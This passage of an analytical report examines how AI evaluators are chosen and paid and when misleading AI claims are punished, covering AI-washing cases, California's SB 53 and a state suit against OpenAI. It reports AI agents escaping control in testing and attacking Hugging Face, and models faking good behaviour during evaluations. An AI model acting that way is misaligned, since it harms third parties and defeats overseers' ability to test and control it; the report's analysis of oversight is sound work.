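Better disclosure would at least let readers compare such arrangements. Transluce will document the conditions it worked under using AEF-1, a standard of minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce also publishes its independence policy, and OpenAI can screen its staff for conflicts of interest. But disclosing a conflict does not remove it, as with the advisers in the coin-jar experiments.

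### Four levels of assurance

Independence and access are separate problems. For access, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation, including how it makes safety decisions. At the top level, they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

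In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put the best existing practice at the first level. They recommended the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and considered the top two not yet feasible. METR's staff can check more for themselves from inside Anthropic, which is a step towards the second level. Transluce's six weeks with selected tests cover too little of OpenAI to count as a review of the whole company.

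A higher level of access doesn't guarantee a franker report. Even an evaluator that sees everything must be willing to publish what it finds, and the company must let it.

### Why let developers choose?

Developers have reasonable arguments for choosing their own evaluators. Few people know how to test the best models, and a bad evaluator can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand, for example, that a model may fake good behaviour during a test. METR is already working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that there are few candidates. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement, apparently by METR staff, that they feel "woefully under-resourced" and can't keep up with the assessments that companies and governments request.

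OpenAI also has a security reason to screen embedded evaluators. They may see unreleased models and details of how a company trains them, which spies and competitors would like to have, so it would be careless to let them in unscreened.

Voluntary arrangements are also quick to set up. METR was inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei's promise, while the main bills in Congress have yet to pass. Speed matters because models change constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

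These arguments justify letting a developer reject an evaluator who is incompetent or a security risk, but they don't require letting it pick the one it likes best. A public body could approve a list of qualified evaluators and let the developer object to particular people for stated reasons. But with so few candidates, the developer could use even a limited right to object to exclude the toughest one.

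Brundage and colleagues say only that alternative ways of paying auditors should be "urgently explored", and none of their eight recommended next steps specifies one. Their caution is sensible, because no one has compared payment models for AI evaluators, and evidence from finance suggests that each has a drawback.

### Licensed verifiers that developers hire

The idea furthest along in legislation is the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that a government licenses to certify that developers meet safety outcomes the government has set. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets" and a version by Dean Ball, which the non-profit Fathom turned into model legislation. Supporters think private verifiers can keep up with the technology better than an agency, and that competition will make them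 improve.

Several legislatures have taken up the idea:

- The FRONTIER Act, as its sponsors introduced it in the US House in July, would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs. These would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers.
- Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 that creates a pilot lasting several years. The state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it.
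- California's SB 813 would have shielded certified developers from liability for some harms. It failed this session.
- Virginia has asked a state commission to study the model.

The FRONTIER Act has since changed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, though it would let the government block dangerous models. Under this version, an IVO would have no such standards to hold a developer to, so it would rely more on its own judgement.

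Under all these schemes, developers would typically choose and pay the IVO, so they could pressure it as issuers pressure rating agencies. Competition among IVOs may make this worse, as Fitch's growth worsened the quality of S&P's and Moody's ratings. Legal benefits add another problem, which Cole and Cooley identified in finance. If a certificate protects a company in court, the company will want one whether or not anyone believes it.

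Developers could shop around for a certificate even if every IVO were honest. If each of Connecticut's five had a 10% chance of wrongly certifying an unsafe developer, and their errors were independent, an unsafe developer that quietly applied to all five would have about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting at least one certificate. Requiring developers to disclose every application would be a simple defence.

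Licensing still has an advantage over the present arrangements, because a government could withdraw the licence of an IVO that was too lenient. But the government would first have to discover that the IVO was too lenient, and a year without harm is weak evidence that a certificate for catastrophic risk was right.

### Evaluators who work for insurers

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. Unlike a rating agency, an insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay the resulting claims, so it has a reason to hire strict evaluators.

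An insurer's incentive to pay for evaluation is limited by the size of the policy. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and its developer has $1 billion of cover. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million. Spending more than that a year on evaluation would lose the insurer money, even if the evaluation removed the danger completely. Insurance is therefore a much better way to fund evaluation for frequent, moderate harms than for catastrophes.

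Developers could also choose among insurers. The insurer that most underestimates the danger can offer the lowest price, so it is likely to win the business. This is another example of the winner's curse. Unlike an over-enthusiastic analyst, the insurer will eventually lose money on its mistakes, but for rare events that could take decades.

Inflated bond ratings benefited some insurers, because a good rating let them hold less capital. AI insurers could come to benefit from lenient evaluations in the same way if regulators set their capital requirements according to the evaluator's findings. An insurer might also press its evaluator to keep a damaging report private, since people suing the developer could use it and the insurer would pay the claim. Some insurers would prefer not to cover AI risks at all. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide on insurers' requests to exclude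 those risks from their policies.

### A common pool with assigned auditors

A government could instead collect a levy from developers and use it to pay auditors assigned by a public body. A similar system led pollution auditors in Gujarat to report more honestly.

OpenAI and Anthropic can afford to pay for outside evaluation. OpenAI's annualised revenue is about $50 billion, and Anthropic's first-half revenue was equivalent to about $33 billion a year. A 0.25% levy on the two companies' revenue would raise a little over $200 million a year, roughly what Anthropic expects to invest alongside Accenture in an average year.

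The small number of evaluators is a harder problem. If four groups were qualified, random assignment would give a developer the same evaluator two years in a row a quarter of the time, and every group would expect to evaluate every developer again soon. The groups also have different skills, and a specialist in reading a model's internal workings may be a poor judge of its biological risks. In Italy, random assignment of auditors improved municipal finances more where the auditor had more expertise. A board that matched evaluators to tasks would have even fewer to choose from.

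A pool would also not remove developers' main source of influence over METR, which is their control over access, since METR already gets its money elsewhere. To remove that influence, the law would have to make developers give the assigned auditor access. Developers could still pressure the auditor by providing data slowly or marking too much of it confidential. They could also lobby the board that assigns auditors and the politicians who set the levy. Opposition from the rating industry helped defeat a similar board for credit ratings before it could assign anyone.

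### Government evaluators

Public employees with a legal right of entry would depend less on a company's goodwill than any of these. Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe a draft US bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. A developer that disputed their findings could not end their access.

Politicians could still pressure evaluators who work for the government. A minister who wants an AI company to build data centres may not welcome a report that its models are unsafe. Evaluators might also feel pressure to be too harsh if their administration is punishing a company, a risk illustrated by Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models.

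Industry can also influence a public reviewer without choosing or paying it. For example, the US insurance regulators' association withdrew its report on private ratings after the industry protested. Governments must compete with rich companies for the same few experts. The European AI Office's contract with METR shows that a regulator may rely on the same private evaluators as the developers.

### An inspector for the evaluators

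Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit US listed companies. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen failed to stop the fraud at Enron. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the PCAOB is funded by a levy on those companies and overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission.

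The AI version would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. It could work alongside any of the payment models. The closest counterpart in the Gujarat experiment is the back-checks, which seemed to make auditors more accurate even at factories that still chose their own auditors. This gives some hope that inspection can help without changing who picks the evaluator.

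An AI inspector could repeat some tests and read the records of others, though it could not remeasure a catastrophic risk the way a college could remeasure smoke from a chimney. The evaluators could put pressure on the inspector, because it would need to hire from the same small group, and so could the politicians who control its powers. It could still do useful work from the first day, such as reading the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report and telling the public whether the redactions were justified.

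## When is a misleading claim about AI punished?

Only a court or regulator can penalize an AI company for a false claim, although an outside evaluator can show that the claim is wrong. The clearest US cases so far involve small vendors whose supposed AI didn't exist or was largely human workers. California did not sue OpenAI over its safety assurances until November 2026.

### What counts as misleading

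Even a true statement can break securities law, which protects people who buy shares and bonds, if it leaves out something investors needed to know. The statement must also be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have thought it important. Consumer law has a similar test, based on what customers would think important.

The authorities don't always have to prove intent. A criminal prosecutor must show that the defendant meant to deceive. But under a provision that the SEC applied in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the agency only has to show that a company was negligent in raising money through a misleading statement. A company can therefore be punished for a claim that it sincerely believed but carelessly failed to check.

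Vague praise usually goes unpunished because courts assume that reasonable buyers ignore words like "revolutionary", which describe nothing measurable. Calling software "remarkably accurate" therefore carries little risk, but a vendor that claims 95% accuracy needs evidence for that figure.

An honest opinion isn't unlawful just because it turns out to be wrong. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in a share-sale document can still mislead if the company doesn't believe it or leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has not consulted a lawyer. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it called a model's risk "low" without testing the model, or against the advice of its own safety staff.

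### Vendors whose AI was missing or partly human

AI washing means making false or exaggerated claims about a product's use of AI or what the AI can do. Five cases show the range of penalties.

| Vendor | Claim | What the authorities found or alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, investment adviser | AI used clients' data to predict which companies were "about to make it big" | Delphia had no such AI | $225,000 penalty, 2024 |
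| Global Predictions, investment adviser | "First regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty, 2024 |
| DoNotPay, legal service | "The world's first robot lawyer" | DoNotPay had not tested its chatbot against a lawyer's work | $193,000 payment, final order 2025 |
| Presto Automation, restaurant technology | Its voice system eliminated human order-taking | Workers abroad entered most orders | Order to stop, no fine, 2025 |
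| Nate, shopping app | AI bought goods "without human intervention" | Almost nothing was automated | Founder charged with fraud, 2025 |

Delphia and Global Predictions settled without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2024). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, brought the DoNotPay case under a rule that advertisers need evidence before they make a claim. The FTC had to prove only that DoNotPay had no good basis for comparing its chatbot to a lawyer, not that the chatbot was worse. The rule suits AI well because the regulator doesn't have to run a difficult test itself.

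Presto's case shows how a company can mislead with a real statistic. In January 2023 Presto told investors that its drive-through system consistently worked without intervention more than 95% of the time. The figure counted only help from restaurant staff, but an investor would have concluded that about one order in twenty needed a person. In the version built on Presto's own technology, software turned speech into text, and workers, mainly in the Philippines and India, read the text and entered every order. A newer version, which Presto began testing that June, still needed them for about 70% of orders.

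Presto had also described the technology as its own when every unit in commercial use ran on another company's software. It had named that company as a partner in one press release, but the SEC decided that Presto had still told investors too little about how much it relied on that company.

Presto's executives knew about the problem. One complained in January 2023 that the company was advertising its accuracy to investors while the "AI is doing NONE of the work". To show that the omission was material, the SEC cited a stock analyst who had assumed the published rate covered all human help and would have considered the truth important in rating the stock.

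Presto raised about $59 million from two share sales while it was making these statements. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because of the company's poor finances. *SEC Enforcement Announces First “AI Washing” Case Against a Public Company* (2025) describes the case as probably the first of its kind.

The allegations against Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, go further. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed purchases by hand. Prosecutors say he restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate, told employees to keep the rate secret and called it a trade secret. Venture capital firms invested more than $40 million. Some asked about automation first, but their expertise was little help without the data. Each of the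 two charges carries up to 20 years in prison, and the SEC has filed a parallel civil suit.

Ordinary frauds can also use AI to lure investors. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes a new SEC suit against two shell companies that allegedly impersonated advisers at well-known firms, offered AI trading signals that didn't exist, and took $12.5 million from more than 300 investors.

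The SEC may act against larger companies next. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* reports that the agency's enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October 2026 that the SEC was reviewing what AI companies tell investors. Reuters named no company under review. SEC staff had said in 2024 that they would look for a "reasonable basis" behind claims about AI's prospects, though that guidance created no new duties.

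### California's ban on false safety statements

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025), which took effect in January 2026, bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk (Mayer Brown, 2025). A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, and they may not mislead anyone about whether they follow it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

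The ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects most honest misjudgements about risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which OpenAI earns in about eleven minutes at an annualised revenue of $50 billion. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty.

Detection is also weak. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped that requirement, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The same bill protected employees who report false statements about risk. This could matter a great deal, since some of the best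 evidence against Presto came from its own executives' messages.

Developers must also report serious safety incidents to a state office. From 2027 the office will publish only anonymous, combined figures, according to another analysis for the California Legislature. Readers therefore won't be able to check a company's public statements against the incidents it reported.

An early accusation under California's AI safety law shows how hard it may be to prove a violation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also operate independently for long periods. OpenAI called the framework's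 wording "ambiguous" and said the model lacked this ability, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure that ability. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

Some safety researchers thought the wording was clear. But if ambiguity is a good defence, a law that holds companies to their own frameworks gives them a reason to write vague ones.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, prohibited developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements about their safety documents. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer of a general-purpose model for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual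 revenue, that would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

### The case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, before the attack, OpenAI gave the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

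OpenAI says the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, as Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. This doesn't address the charge that OpenAI described its safeguards inaccurately, though it may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue.

The complaint's title page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. One likely reason is that the known attacks did far less damage than SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, so OpenAI could argue that its assurances didn't cover such attacks. The unfair competition law covers any business practice likely to deceive the public, and the state doesn't have to prove intent.

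Some of the alleged assurances should be easier to test than others. OpenAI's records can show whether anyone was monitoring the agents. Whether a test environment was secure enough is more of a judgement, and an assurance that it was may have seemed reasonable until the first agent escaped. The state says that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of escapes in the preceding weeks. OpenAI was deceiving people if it ignored the signs and kept reassuring them, but it may only have been careless if it missed them.

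Florida's attorney general filed a similar suit in June, accusing OpenAI of releasing ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe. On 12 November, four non-profits sued five developers under California's unfair competition law. The title of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) indicates that the non-profits mainly want to stop AI development rather than correct what the companies say about it.

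### What changed when Anthropic sold shares

Anthropic took on a much larger liability for its statements when it went public. To sell shares, a US company files a registration statement, which includes the prospectus that investors read. If it contains a material falsehood or half-truth, people who bought the shares can sue without showing that the company was dishonest or even careless. The directors and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability by proving that they investigated properly, but the company can't. The banks therefore have a reason to check a client's claims, although their analysts have a reason to judge them favorably.

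The damages could be large, but they depend on the share price. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each. If the price was $73 when investors sued, they could claim up to $10 a share, or about $9.8 billion. Anthropic could reduce that amount by showing that part of the fall had other causes. If the price stayed above $83, investors would have almost nothing to claim, however misleading the prospectus was. They are therefore most likely to challenge an exaggeration after the share price has fallen.

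US law protects a listed company's forecasts from investors' lawsuits if the company labels them as forecasts and adds meaningful warnings, but this protection does not cover forecasts made in an initial public offering. Anthropic's leaders can therefore now make predictions to investors that would have been legally riskier in the prospectus.

Prospectuses also list risk factors. These warnings give a company some legal protection, but they can mislead if the harm has already happened. Courts have let investors sue Alphabet and Facebook over warnings that described past problems as possibilities. An AI company would risk the same kind of lawsuit if it warned that its agents might escape from a test environment when it knew that some already had.

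A company can be liable for misleading claims in its advertising even if its filings are cautious. The SEC's case against Presto relied on press releases and investor presentations as well as formal filings. Lawyers can now compare Anthropic's launch announcements with its prospectus.

A statement can be incomplete without being clearly unlawful. For example, Anthropic said in August that AI was "not yet" doubling the speed of its research. An investor might object that the company hid how close its private estimate was to doubling, but Anthropic could reply that the statement was true.

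OpenAI has no prospectus to compare with its marketing, but private companies must also tell investors the truth. Nate was private too.

### Does punishment make claims more accurate?

The evidence from finance is mixed. Analysts' favouritism disappeared at the banks that regulators punished, but those banks also had to change how they managed and paid analysts. Fines alone did not measurably change credit ratings.

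Presto's public claims became more accurate before anyone punished it. After learning that the SEC was investigating, it disclosed in October 2023 that it used human agents. In November it said that over 70% of orders needed them. In December it explained that this figure applied only to the few restaurants with the newest version, and that most of the others needed human agents for every order. The SEC's order came more than a year later. This is only one case, but the investigation seems to have improved Presto's disclosures more than the penalty did.

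The fines on vendors are probably too small to deter much. If regulators catch one in ten advisers that behave as Delphia did, the expected penalty is $22,500, and a single wealthy client could be worth that much. The prospect of prison deters founders more, but prosecutors must prove intent, and few will find evidence as good as a hidden dashboard.

Vendor fraud is also much easier to prove than a misleading safety judgement, because an investigator can count the workers in a call centre but nobody can look up the true probability of a catastrophe. Courts will therefore have more success assessing claims about the facts behind a judgement, such as which tests the developer ran, which safeguards were on and how many incidents it knew about. Penalties for misstating those facts could help readers, who need the facts to make their own judgement.

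Penalties could also lead companies to publish fewer facts. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a LessWrong summary of the law, objects that its ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk at all. SB 53 limits this effect by requiring large developers to publish frameworks and risk assessments, and its good-faith exception should reassure honest companies. But nothing requires a researcher to give a frank interview or a company to put numbers in a blog post.

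Caution may also lead developers to make vaguer statements instead of staying silent. Suppose a developer finds that agents escaped in 12 of 4,000 test runs. If it publishes those figures and later discovers a thirteenth escape, a lawyer can call the first count misleading. If it says only that it "continues to address unexpected behaviour", nobody can disprove the statement, but readers learn almost nothing from it.

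California's suit could encourage that kind of caution. OpenAI told the attorney general's office about the 80 losses of control, and the figure became one of the most quoted parts of the case against it. But withholding information is risky too, because the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public material and redacted messages.
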